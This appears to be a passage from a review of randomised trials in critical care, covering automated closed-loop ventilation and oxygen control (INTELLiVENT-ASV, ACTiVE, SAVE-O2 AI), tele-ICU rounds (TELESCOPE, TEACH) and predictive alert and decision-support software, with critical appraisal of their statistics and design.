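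In a vignette, participants also already know that the patient needs a decision. At a hub, staff have to choose which of many patients to look at, and may leave one case half finished when another becomes urgent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used a more realistic setup, in which an AI made suggestions aloud while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It also found signs of overreliance, but each consultation still involved only one doctor and one patient.

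The most important omission from these experiments may be the bedside colleague. Festor and colleagues did include a nurse, who followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind about an unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their decision, both juniors who had planned to stop the recommendation and then let it through. A real nurse who had watched the patient for hours might instead push the doctor to stop it. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* points out that when a doctor and a model work from the same data, their agreement is not independent confirmation. This applies especially to a hub intensivist, who sees much the same record as the software. The experiments do not show how often a nurse in the room could persuade a doctor on a screen who already agrees with the machine.

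## Randomised trials of automated ventilation and oxygen

Randomised trials of closed-loop ventilation assign patients to either an automated ventilator or one that staff adjust by hand. The main trials took place in ordinary hospitals with experienced staff at the bedside, not in tele-ICUs.

### How INTELLiVENT-ASV chooses its settings

A ventilator has to remove carbon dioxide and get oxygen into the blood without using pressures that injure the lungs. Carbon dioxide removal depends on how much fresh air reaches the lungs each minute, which depends on the size and rate of the breaths. Blood oxygen depends mainly on the share of oxygen in the gas and on the PEEP.

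INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, has one controller for carbon dioxide and another for oxygen. According to the company's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), staff enter the patient's sex and height, which the ventilator uses to calculate a predicted body weight. They also set target ranges for exhaled carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation, and limits on how far the ventilator may adjust each setting.

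The carbon dioxide controller works differently depending on whether the patient is trying to breathe. The ventilator classes the patient as active after five spontaneous breaths in a row, provided some further conditions are met. If the patient is passive, the controller measures the carbon dioxide at the end of each exhaled breath and gives more air per minute when the reading is too high. If the patient is active, it aims for a target breathing rate, as Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013) explain in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*. In both cases, the software calculates the size of each breath and adjusts the pressure to deliver it.

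The oxygen controller reads the patient's saturation from a pulse oximeter and adjusts PEEP and the oxygen concentration. It takes the combinations from published tables that pair each oxygen level with a PEEP, according to *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements*. INTELLiVENT-ASV is therefore rule-based, unlike VentAI and DeepVent, which were learned from patient records. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* classes it as a computerised protocol for the same reason.

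The targets come from presets that staff can override. According to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the main trial of this mode, the targets for most patients are exhaled carbon dioxide of 35–45 mmHg and a saturation of 92–96%. After a brain injury, the software keeps carbon dioxide close to 35 mmHg and saturation at 95–99%, and staff set the PEEP themselves. For acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflammation fills the lungs with fluid, the target saturation is 88–94% and the software tends to use a higher PEEP. Staff choose the preset, so a wrong diagnosis gives the controller the wrong target. Staff also choose the limits. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, restricts PEEP to 5–12 cmH2O and oxygen to 30–100%.

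Exhaled carbon dioxide is an indirect measure of the level in the blood. In badly damaged lungs, some areas receive air but little blood, so the exhaled reading is too low. If it is 40 mmHg while the blood level is 60, the controller does not respond, and the patient's blood becomes steadily more acidic. Staff therefore have to take a blood sample, compare the two values and shift the target if they differ by 5 mmHg or more. Hamilton Medical lists a required shift of more than 20 mmHg as a limitation on using the mode.

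Arnal's team used INTELLiVENT-ASV for 100 patients in a French ICU, from soon after they went on a ventilator until they came off it or died. Its carbon dioxide and oxygen controllers were both on for 95% of the time. In two patients, staff switched off the carbon dioxide controller for a day because a mismatch between carbon dioxide levels in the breath and blood had led to severe acidosis. In seven others, they switched off the oxygen controller for a day because the oximeter signal was poor, and five of these patients were in shock. Arnal and colleagues, whose listed affiliations include Hamilton Medical, report no safety issues. That fairly describes what happened to the patients, but it depended on people in the room noticing the problems. The oximeter also tended to fail in very sick patients, for whom a small hospital would most want help.

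### The rate that needs the least work

A ventilator can deliver the same seven litres of air a minute in a few large breaths or many small ones. Large breaths take more work because the lungs resist stretching. Small breaths waste more air because part of every breath only fills the dead space, the windpipe and other airways where no gas exchange happens. Moving air quickly through narrow airways also takes work. A breathing rate somewhere in between takes the least work.

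Otis and colleagues analysed this in 1950 to understand how people breathe without a machine. The version that ventilators use includes a later simplification by Mead, which van der Staay and Chatburn (2018), in *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes*, write as:

f = [√(1 + 4π² × RC × V_A ÷ V_D) − 1] ÷ (2π² × RC)

Here f is the number of breaths per second, V_A is the air that gets past the dead space, in litres per second, and V_D is the dead space, in litres. RC is the time constant, in seconds, which describes how quickly the lungs empty. The ventilator measures it from the flow of exhaled air.

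For example, a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg might need 7 litres a minute and have a time constant of 0.6 seconds. At the usual estimate of 2.2 ml/kg, the dead space is 154 ml. V_A depends on the breathing rate, so the ventilator has to start with a guess and correct it, as Becher, Adelmeier and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adaptive mechanical ventilation with automated minimization of mechanical power*. At 15 breaths a minute, the dead space takes up 2.3 litres and leaves 4.7 litres a minute, or 0.078 litres a second. The formula then gives 0.220 breaths a second, or 13.2 a minute. Putting 13.2 back in gives 13.7, and a few more rounds settle at 13.6 breaths a minute. Seven litres divided by 13.6 is 515 ml per breath, or 7.4 ml/kg.

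Changing only the time constant gives quite different breaths:

| Lungs | Time constant | Breaths per minute | Breath size | Per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff, as in ARDS | 0.4 s | 15.2 | 462 ml | 6.6 ml |
| The example above | 0.6 s | 13.6 | 515 ml | 7.4 ml |
| Obstructed, slow to empty | 1.2 s | 10.9 | 640 ml | 9.1 ml |

Arnal and colleagues saw the same pattern in passive patients, with a median tidal volume of 7.5 ml/kg in ARDS and 9.9 ml/kg in chronic obstructive lung disease. Slow breathing gives obstructed lungs time to empty, but the breaths are much larger than the usual lung-protective target of about 6 ml/kg.

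The goal of least work is open to dispute. Van der Staay and Chatburn point out that the equation describes a person whose breathing muscles pull air in smoothly, whereas these ventilators push it in at a constant pressure. Engineers first built the equation into a ventilator to encourage patients to breathe for themselves, and most research on the harm from large breaths came later. A rule that minimised only the power spent on stretching the lungs would make each breath twice the dead space, which is 308 ml in the example, at a much faster rate.

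Becher and colleagues compared the Otis rule with a newer one that gives smaller breaths, on another company's ventilator. Each of the 20 patients spent an hour on each rule. The newer rule cut the average breath from 8.2 to 7.2 ml/kg, but oxygenation was slightly worse. An hour is far too short to show which rule is better for patients.

### Weaning and fallback

Automation might save time mainly during weaning, the last stage of ventilation, when staff reduce the machine's support and test whether the patient can breathe alone. If nobody checks overnight, a patient who was ready at midnight may stay on the ventilator until the morning round.

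INTELLiVENT-ASV's optional Quick Wean function checks for this continuously. According to The Bottom Line, it lowers the ventilator's target for air delivered and lets exhaled carbon dioxide rise by up to 5 mmHg, which encourages the patient to take over breathing. If breathing becomes too weak or stops, oxygen falls, or circulation becomes unstable, the ventilator restores the earlier level of support.

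Staff can also have the ventilator run a spontaneous breathing trial, a test of about 30 minutes with minimal support (5 cmH2O of pressure for each breath and a PEEP of 5). The patient passes by staying stable throughout. Otherwise the ventilator stops the test, returns to the previous support and records the change. The ventilator cannot remove the breathing tube, so a clinician has to judge whether the patient is awake enough and can cough, and somebody must be able to put the tube back if that judgement is wrong.

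The machine returns control to clinicians when its inputs are unreliable. Its controllers can be automatic, manual or frozen, and an alarm sounds when the oxygen controller switches off.

### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (JAMA, 2026) reports the largest test of this mode. The trial, ACTiVE, ran in seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland from October 2020 to June 2025. It enrolled adults who had been on a ventilator for less than an hour and whom doctors expected to need it for at least a day. Half received INTELLiVENT-ASV, while staff adjusted the ventilator manually under a protocol for the other half.

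Because an hour is too short to find a relative and explain a trial, the researchers randomised patients first and asked for consent within 72 hours, as Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) set out in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*. They could not use a patient's data without consent. They randomised 1,514 patients and analysed 1,201, after losing 150 from the closed-loop group and 163 from the conventional group. Losing a fifth of the patients after treatment has begun could distort a trial, for instance if relatives of patients who died quickly were harder to reach. The losses were nearly equal (20% and 21%), so a large distortion is unlikely.

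The main outcome was ventilator-free days out of 28, with the usual score of zero for anyone who died.

| | Closed loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 602 | 599 |
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days of ventilation in survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

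Automation did not increase ventilator-free days (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The odds ratio compares the full distribution of results, not just the medians, so it can favour conventional ventilation even though the closed-loop median is slightly higher. Assuming that a ratio above 1 favours automation, any benefit within the interval is very small.

The differences in oxygen shortage and rescue treatment look useful, but they were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Staff also knew each patient's group when they decided whether to turn the patient over.

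"Ventilation quality" was better with the closed loop. This measure sorts breathing into optimal, acceptable and critical zones during an early 24-hour period. The critical zone accounted for 27% in the closed-loop group and 45% in the conventional group, according to The Bottom Line. But only 13% of patients, about 156 people, had enough data, because not every centre could collect it from the ventilator. The odds ratio of 1.5 has an interval of 1.43 to 1.57, which is far too narrow for 156 patients. The analysis probably counted many measurements from each patient, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The measure is also partly circular, because it scores higher when carbon dioxide and oxygen stay within range, and the controller is built to keep them there.

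Botta, van Meenen and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, found no such advantage for oxygenation alone. In 53 patients who spent three hours on each kind of ventilation, the average share of breaths in the optimal zone was 46% with both. Most of these patients were stable, so automation may have had little to improve.

ACTiVE is reassuring about the mode's safety for the kind of patient it enrolled, but it doesn't rule out a moderate increase in deaths. The hazard ratio for death was 1.04, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.25. The researchers designed the trial to show that automation was better, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than ruling out a harmful one. The Bottom Line therefore goes somewhat too far in concluding that the mode is safe, as does *Beyond equipoise* (Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues,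 2026) in describing the outcomes as equivalent.

ACTiVE excluded several groups whom a tele-ICU would have to treat, including people with a body mass index over 40, muscle or nerve diseases that prolong ventilation, lungs that could not expand normally before the illness, or a recent operation to remove lung tissue. It also excluded patients whose pulse oximeter readings were unreliable from the start, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the sensor is wrong.

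### Why the Cochrane review looks more favourable

ACTiVE's results were surprising because a Cochrane review published eight months earlier had found benefits from automated systems. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 trials with 5,052 participants, nearly all adults. Automated systems shortened ventilation by 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%), which NEJM Clinician converts to 1.7 fewer days. Patients also left the ICU sooner, and about a quarter fewer needed the breathing tube put back. There was no clear difference in deaths between automated and non-automated weaning.

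Rose and colleagues reviewed ten commercial systems and one non-commercial one, and rated the evidence as moderately certain. Their search ended in February 2024, too early to include ACTiVE.

The difference in results may be explained by trial size. The 62 trials averaged about 80 people each, whereas ACTiVE analysed 1,201. In trials that small, chance produces some large effects, and those are the easiest to publish. The result of another large trial, PROMIZING, fits this explanation. It tested a different automated mode, which scales its help to the patient's own effort, and found no difference in the time patients took to come off the ventilator, according to Schultz and colleagues.

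ACTiVE may have been too small. Its planners wanted to detect a gain of 1.5 ventilator-free days, and they assumed an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 9. The middle half of patients ranged from 0 to about 26 days, a wider spread than planned for, so the trial probably had less power than intended. The possible gain was also small, because survivors in the conventional group spent 2.6 days on the ventilator, and 24% of that is only 15 hours.

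But lack of power cannot be the whole explanation, because survivors on the closed loop spent 0.7 days longer on the ventilator, with an interval from about zero to 1.4 days longer. That result fits poorly with a true saving of 15 hours.

The care in the comparison group seems a better explanation. The Cochrane review accepted trials in which control patients had usual care with no weaning protocol. In ACTiVE, staff gave the conventional group small breaths and checked three times a day whether patients on full ventilation could start to breathe for themselves and whether breathing tubes could come out. Continuous automated checks improve much less on three checks a day than on a single check that staff may forget. NEJM Clinician makes a similar point about variable practice in the earlier studies.

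The results of the Cochrane trials also varied far more than chance would explain, with an estimated 87% of the variation reflecting real differences between trials (I² = 87%). This is consistent with the benefit depending on local care, but differences between the eleven systems or between surgical and medical patients could also explain it.

The point at which a trial starts also affects its result. ACTiVE began within an hour of the start of ventilation, when the illness largely determines how long a patient will need the ventilator. About a quarter of its patients had had a cardiac arrest, and another quarter were ventilated for neurological reasons. Patients who do not wake up will stay on the ventilator however well it is adjusted. A trial that starts once patients are recovering leaves out the earlier days of ventilation, so the same saving in hours is a larger percentage. This can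 explain a smaller relative effect in ACTiVE, but not the absence of any saving, since its patients also went through weaning.

The extent to which weaning was automated may also matter. The protocol recommended Quick Wean for all patients, but clinicians decided whether to use the automated breathing trial and when to remove the tube. Continuous checking has no benefit if the ventilator detects that a patient is ready at 3 a.m. and nobody acts until 9 a.m.

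Taken together, the two results make the 1.7 days a poor forecast for an ICU that already has a good protocol and enough people to follow it. An ICU without those things might gain more. That is a reasonable guess from the pooled trials, but ACTiVE did not test it. (Marcus Schultz is an author of both studies and worked part-time for Hamilton Medical from January 2022 to January 2023, which is worth knowing but hardly explains a result that disappointed the company's product.)

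### Automatic oxygen without a ventilator

A simpler closed-loop system controls only the flow of oxygen to patients who breathe for themselves. SAVE-O2 AI, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, tested such a system in 300 adults at four American hospitals. Only a quarter were in an ICU, and the patients were receiving 1–10 litres of oxygen a minute through a nasal tube or mask for lung disease, injuries, burns or urgent surgical conditions.

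The O2matic PRO100 device read oxygen saturation from its own sensor and adjusted the flow between 0 and 15 litres a minute for up to three days. Its target was 92–94%, though 90–96% counted as on target in the trial. Nurses and respiratory therapists adjusted the oxygen for the other patients. According to Critical Care Reviews, they typically checked every one or two hours in the ICU and every four to eight hours on the wards.

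Douin's slides, *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*, report that patients on the device spent 85% of the time within the target range, compared with 63% under manual control. Most of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen, as time above 96% fell from 29% to 9%. Time below 88%, the more immediate danger, fell from 3.6% to 2.0%, or from about 52 minutes a day to 29.

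These are process measures, and the trial showed no benefit in patient outcomes. Fourteen patients on the device and 11 under manual control went on to need stronger breathing support, and four and five, respectively, died in hospital. There were too few of these events to show either benefit or harm. Selection was also narrow. The researchers screened 2,663 people and excluded, among others, 252 they expected to need more breathing support soon.

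Every patient wore a second oximeter, usually on the other hand. Automation increased the time on target by 28 percentage points on the sensor that controlled the device, but by 14 points on the hospital's separate sensor. A controller responds to its own sensor's readings, including any errors. If that sensor reads two points too high, the device will hold the reading at 93% while the true value is 91%. The 14-point gain is therefore the fairer estimate, and it is still substantial.

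The second sensor, from the hospital's own oximeter, also kept the patient linked to central monitoring, because the PRO100 sounded its alarms only in the patient's room. In one patient, a poor signal during sleep drove the oxygen flow up to 15 litres a minute and a nosebleed followed, which shows why someone needs to monitor the alarms. The researchers then required humidified oxygen for flows above 8 litres a minute. The same fault could do more serious harm in a patient with chronic lung disease who retains carbon dioxide.

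The trial's name is misleading because the "AI" in it does not stand for artificial intelligence. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry gives the name as "Autonomous Oxygen Titration Intervention (SAVE-O2 AI)". CU Anschutz (2026), which led the trial, nevertheless announced it as a test of an AI system. Critical Care Reviews describes the device as a closed-loop controller that follows trends in the readings. This is ordinary control engineering, and the device is most likely rule-based, like INTELLiVENT-ASV. Neither trial is evidence that software trained on patient data can safely adjust a treatment.

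### What a trial under remote supervision would have to measure

Both trials relied on staff who could reach the patient in person. The ACTiVE centres had doctors and nurses on site who were responsible for the ventilator, and some patients were already on INTELLiVENT-ASV before randomisation. In SAVE-O2 AI, an ICU nurse typically looked after two patients and a ward nurse four or five. No comparable trial appears to have tested either device with the expert at a hub and a bedside team that had little experience of ventilation. Automation might help most in that setting, because hub staff generally can't change the settings themselves.

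A useful trial would compare closed-loop with conventional ventilation in hospitals that all use the same hub. It would be safer to randomise by hospital or by period than by patient. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients* notes that staff who switch a patient back from the automated mode tend to copy its settings, and a nurse caring for one patient of each kind might similarly copy settings from one to the other. The trial would need to report the usual outcomes, such as deaths, ventilator-free days and reintubations, as well as several that ACTiVE did not report.

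Reducing staff workload is much of the reason for buying these machines. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* cites a review of 51 trials as showing that automation reduces workload, but the studies have mostly counted changes to settings. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a trial of 24 patients with ARDS, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automated mode and 17 without it. If each adjustment takes two minutes, that saves a quarter of an hour per patient per day. Schultz and colleagues concede that neither ACTiVE nor PROMIZING measured workload, and that automation could increase it or just move it to someone else.

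Automated ventilation could increase staff workload by setting off more alarms. In the three-hour comparison by Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, the automated mode set off an average of 6.9 oxygen-related alarms per patient, compared with 1.4 in the conventional mode. At those rates, a hub with 40 ventilated patients would receive about 92 alarms an hour with the automated mode and 19 with the conventional one. A few patients caused many of the alarms (the medians were 2 and 0), and some of the extra alarms only reported that the controller had reached a limit or switched off, though staff would still have to check them. A trial should therefore record working time and interruptions at both the hub and the bedside, including calls between them, and ask staff how demanding the work was. Schultz and colleagues also suggest counting "caregiver-viable days", on which staff can safely deliver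 care, but minutes and telephone calls would be easier to define.

For every sensor failure, the trial should log when the signal became unreliable, what the machine did next, when hub staff noticed and when somebody in the room fixed it. At the rate Arnal and colleagues found, about 42 of 600 patients on the closed loop would need their oxygen controller off for a day because of a poor signal, which is enough to measure delays. An independent oximeter would measure how long the patient's oxygen was actually out of range, as it did in SAVE-O2 AI. The trial would also have to record how often staff compared exhaled carbon dioxide with a blood sample, and how long a mismatch lasted, since a small hospital may have nobody free to take a blood sample at night.

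A working controller can also hide a patient's deterioration. If the lungs are failing, the controller may keep the saturation at 93% by raising the oxygen from 40% to 80%, so the saturation on the hub's screen looks fine until the controller reaches its limit. Researchers could measure how long hub staff take to notice that support is rising, and whether an alert triggered by changes in the machine's settings shortens the delay.

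Randomised trials should also measure the delay between a successful automated breathing trial and removal of the tube. A hospital where nobody can reinsert a tube at night may sensibly wait until morning to remove it, which would cancel much of the benefit of faster weaning.

Even a trial as large as ACTiVE could miss rare but serious failures. If 600 patients were ventilated by the closed-loop system under remote supervision and none had a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. The hospitals would therefore have to keep counting failures after the trial.

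## Randomised trials of remote care and predictive alerts

Remote intensivists and alerts, unlike closed-loop ventilators, rely on the bedside team to change treatment. Randomised trials have almost always tested remote specialists and alert software separately.

### TELESCOPE

The largest trial of remote intensive care, TELESCOPE, took place in 30 Brazilian ICUs where intensivists did not routinely lead daily rounds. Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*, report on 17,024 patients, including 1,794 from a baseline period before the video rounds began. The team randomised whole ICUs instead of individual patients. In half the ICUs, an intensivist joined the bedside team by video each weekday to review the patients and agree a plan for the day. These ICUs also received treatment protocols and had monthly meetings about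 their results. The other ICUs continued their usual care.

| | Remote rounds | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients after the baseline period | 7,471 | 7,759 | |
| Average ICU stay | 8.1 days | 7.1 days | 8.2% longer (5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer) |
| Died in hospital | 41.6% | 40.2% | odds ratio 0.93 (0.78 to 1.12) |
| Average ventilator-free days | 8.2 | 9.2 | ratio 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) |

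The figures for deaths and ventilator-free days come from Critical Care Reviews' *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*, an appraisal with the same title as the trial. The raw death rate was higher with remote rounds, but the odds ratio for death is below 1 because the analysis adjusts for differences between the groups, such as the share of patients on a ventilator at admission (49% in the remote group and 42% in the other).

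TELESCOPE is more conclusive about length of stay than about deaths. The interval for length of stay extends to a reduction of about 5%, or nine hours, which is far less than the day and a half the team had hoped to detect. For deaths, the adjusted difference ranges from 4.2 fewer per 100 patients to 1.9 more, so the trial doesn't rule out four fewer deaths per 100, which would be a large benefit.

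That range is wide for such a big trial because patients in the same ICU share staff, equipment and local habits. In the systematic review *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025) calculate that the 15,230 patients provided about as much information as 1,505 independent ones.

Length of stay is also an awkward measure of success. A patient who is ready to leave may wait days for a ward bed, and a patient who survives stays longer than if they had died on the second day.

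Remote specialists made 151,723 recommendations, and the bedside teams accepted 74% of them, or about 15 per patient. Even so, the care the trial measured did not clearly improve. Patients with remote rounds had a normal oxygen saturation on 53% of days, compared with 37% under usual care, but the adjusted ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.61.

Two other things may have weakened the effect. Rounds took place on 68% of eligible patient-days, and on fewer than half of all patient-days counting weekends and holidays. Nearly three-quarters of the patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began, when both groups received the same COVID-19 protocols and training videos.

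TELESCOPE tested only daily rounds, so its result does not settle whether continuous monitoring with alerts works. Daily rounds are meant to improve the treatment plan, whereas alerts are meant to shorten delays. If a patient's blood pressure started to fall at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the TELESCOPE intensivist would not have looked at that patient until Monday. Staff watching live data at a hub might notice within minutes and, if they had the authority, order treatment. The result does count against the more general assumption that giving a short-staffed ICU access to a remote specialist must help its patients.

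A successor, TELESCOPE 2, adds coordinated care from several professions and a quality and safety programme to the intensivist's rounds. Its protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, describes a trial in 25 Brazilian ICUs, with patients joining from January 2024 to January 2026. No results appear to be available yet, and even a good result would provide little evidence about alerts.

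### Smaller trials in Germany and in children's ICUs

Pscheidl and colleagues searched for randomised trials up to September 2025 and found only three that tested tele-ICU care for adults. Two of these took place in Germany and had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ICU begins with usual care and switches to the new service at a randomly chosen time.

In one trial, 9.8% of telemedicine patients died in the ICU, compared with 4.2% of patients receiving usual care. But staff had tended to choose sicker patients for telemedicine. After adjustment for age, severity and hospital, the odds ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.79, so the trial does not show that telemedicine harmed patients.

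The other German trial, ERIC, ran in and around Berlin. Its intervention led hospitals to follow agreed quality standards more closely, according to *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, a companion to the TELESCOPE 2 protocol. But deaths within 180 days were about the same in both groups (risk ratio 1.02, interval 0.76 to 1.36), and so was quality of life. ERIC had 1,462 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on survival.

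Selection also undermined a trial in 16 Brazilian children's ICUs, which Silva, Klever and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of the use of telemedicine in pediatric intensive care units*. In eight of the ICUs, a remote children's intensivist held a one-hour video round each weekday for up to ten patients, or about six minutes per child. The average stay was 11.5 days with remote rounds and 10.4 days without. With remote rounds, 69 of 736 children died (9.4%), compared with 36 of 657 (5.5%) without. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.80, but the confidence interval of 0.77 to 4.17 includes anything from a modest benefit to serious harm.

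The ICUs themselves decided which children to enter, and those with remote rounds seem to have picked the ones they most wanted to discuss. A standard severity score predicted 33 deaths in the remote group and 19 in the other. Both groups therefore had about twice as many deaths as predicted, which suggests that selection explains most of the gap. (The bedside teams were not used to the score, so this is only a rough check.)

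The exclusions were also uneven. Silva and colleagues left out children in the remote group who never had a remote consultation, but had no equivalent rule for the control group. A child who arrived on Friday evening and recovered by Sunday could count only in the control group, which would make stays with remote care look longer. The sponsor ended the project early, with 1,393 of the planned 1,600 children. The trial is too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

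### TEACH: prompting one treatment at the right time

Intermountain Health, a hospital group based in Utah, gave remote staff a much narrower task in a trial called TEACH. Patients on ventilators often receive sedatives, and too much sedation can keep them on the machine after their lungs have recovered. Guidelines therefore recommend that each day, if it is safe, the bedside team pause the sedative, see whether the patient wakes, and then run a spontaneous breathing trial.

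Intermountain Healthcare, as the group was then called, explains that several members of the team have to coordinate pausing sedation and testing the patient's breathing. If the nurse pauses the sedative at 8 a.m. and the respiratory therapist is busy until 10, the patient may become agitated and be put back on the drug before anyone tests their breathing. A remote colleague who can see both schedules could arrange for the nurse and therapist to be at the bedside together.

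*Implementation of coordinated spontaneous awakening and breathing trials* (Grissom, Holubkov and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of a trial in 12 hospitals with 15 ICUs. In every hospital, supervisors review how often staff carry out the paired awakening and breathing test and give the staff feedback. In half of the hospitals, remote staff also follow the patients in real time and prompt and assist the bedside team. The trial measures how often teams do the test and how many ventilator-free days patients have.

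TEACH has an advantage over TELESCOPE because its prompts lead to a treatment supported by good evidence. In an earlier randomised trial, pairing the two steps lowered the risk of death within a year by about a third. If the remote prompts make the test more common, patients should benefit.

The trial began in September 2022 with a target of 13,400 patients, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Telehealth-Enabled, Real-time Audit and Feedback for Clinician AdHerence (TEACH)*. Decentrialz's copy of the same registry entry gives a planned length of 215 weeks, which would put the end in October 2026. No results appear to have been published. The trial evaluates prompts from remote clinicians, not from a predictive model, though software could list the patients due for the test.

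### Ten trials of software that warns or advises

The best starting point on software is a systematic review, *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026). It covers ten randomised trials up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. In eight trials, the software improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol, and two trials reported fewer deaths.

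A trial that measures many processes can find a significant difference in at least one of them by chance. If it measures ten independent processes and the software affects none of them, the probability of this is about 40%. Chance alone would not easily produce such a finding in eight out of ten trials, but the finding doesn't mean that software improved most of what the trials measured.

One of the two trials with fewer deaths tested a sepsis prediction model, and is almost certainly the small trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues. The review *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* gives the results. The trial included 142 adults in medical-surgical ICUs. For 67 of them, a machine learning model alerted the care team to possible severe sepsis. With these alerts, the average hospital stay was 10.3 days and 9.0% of patients died in hospital, compared with 13 days and 21.3% without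 them.

Those percentages correspond to 6 deaths with the alerts and 16 without. With one more death in the alert group, the difference would not have been statistically significant on a simple test. The effect is also implausibly large. The benefit of an alert is limited to the benefit of the earlier treatment it prompts, and giving antibiotics and fluids somewhat earlier to the patients who have sepsis is unlikely to prevent more than half of all deaths in an ICU. The result justified a bigger trial, but it is a poor estimate of the reduction in deaths a hospital should expect.

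### CONCERN and the evidence from wards

The second trial with fewer deaths tested an early-warning system, most likely CONCERN, whose trial results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Its model is designed to use signs of nurses' concern, such as how often and when they check a patient. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the software converts these patterns into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see.

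The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions over a year. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Patients in the units with the score also went home sooner.

This is much stronger evidence than the sepsis trial, but most of it can't be about intensive care. CONCERN included both ICUs and ordinary wards, and its death rate was below 1%, compared with about 40% in TELESCOPE, so the great majority of its patients must have been on wards. If Munoz and colleagues counted all 60,000 admissions, well over half of the patients they describe as ICU patients came from a trial that took place mostly outside ICUs.

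Another weakness of the design is that it included only 74 units, whose death rates differ greatly. If chance put a few more ICUs or cancer wards in the usual-care group, that group's death rate would be higher regardless of the software. Statistical adjustment can correct for some of this. The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. A fall from 0.95% to 0.55% would mean that over 40% of deaths were avoidable, but many people who die in hospital have illnesses that nobody can reverse. CONCERN probably helped, but by less than the trial found.

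Hub staff could use a score like CONCERN's to learn of worries at the bedside, but the signal may be weaker in an ICU because nurses there already record every patient's vital signs at least hourly.

Other ward trials have had mixed results. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, includes a trial with 19,116 patients in which alerts went to the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific for patients who later died or moved to the ICU, but sending them changed neither outcome. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, with 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, the alerts went directly to a rapid response team, which attends to deteriorating patients. The ICU transfer rate was 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without.

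SCREEN, a much larger trial on wards in five Saudi hospitals, found lower mortality. It tested a simple rule-based sepsis alert in a stepped-wedge design between October 2019 and July 2021, according to Critical Care Reviews. Every ward started without visible alerts and gained them later, so the months with alerts overlapped more with the pandemic, and the analysis had to separate the effect of the alerts from changes over time. Together, CONCERN and SCREEN suggest that alerts can save lives, but neither shows that they do so in an ICU, where patients already have a nurse close by and continuous monitoring.

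*Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022), a conference abstract, describes a trial that randomised 305 patients in an ICU in Malmö, Sweden, to sepsis alerts or standard care. The researchers also ran the model silently on the standard-care group. Their main aim was to measure its accuracy, which they could do in this group without alerts changing the outcomes.

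### Trials since November 2025

Apart from the trials of automated ventilation and oxygen, the newer work mostly concerns large language models. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a study in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego, which compared the standard sepsis process with recommendations from a language model made by Clariyon. The study tested whether near-real-time feedback made 66 physicians follow the required steps in sepsis care more closely. The report describes the results as promising, but compliance is another process measure, and the patients had not yet reached an ICU.

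Tundra Space's *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Generative AI-Assisted Multidisciplinary Decision Support* describes a pilot trial with 15 participants in a medical ICU. The participants worked with and without AI-generated advice in separate periods, and filled in questionnaires about workload, confidence and satisfaction. The trial's registered completion date is May 2026. The trial can show whether doctors found the advice usable, but not whether patients did better.

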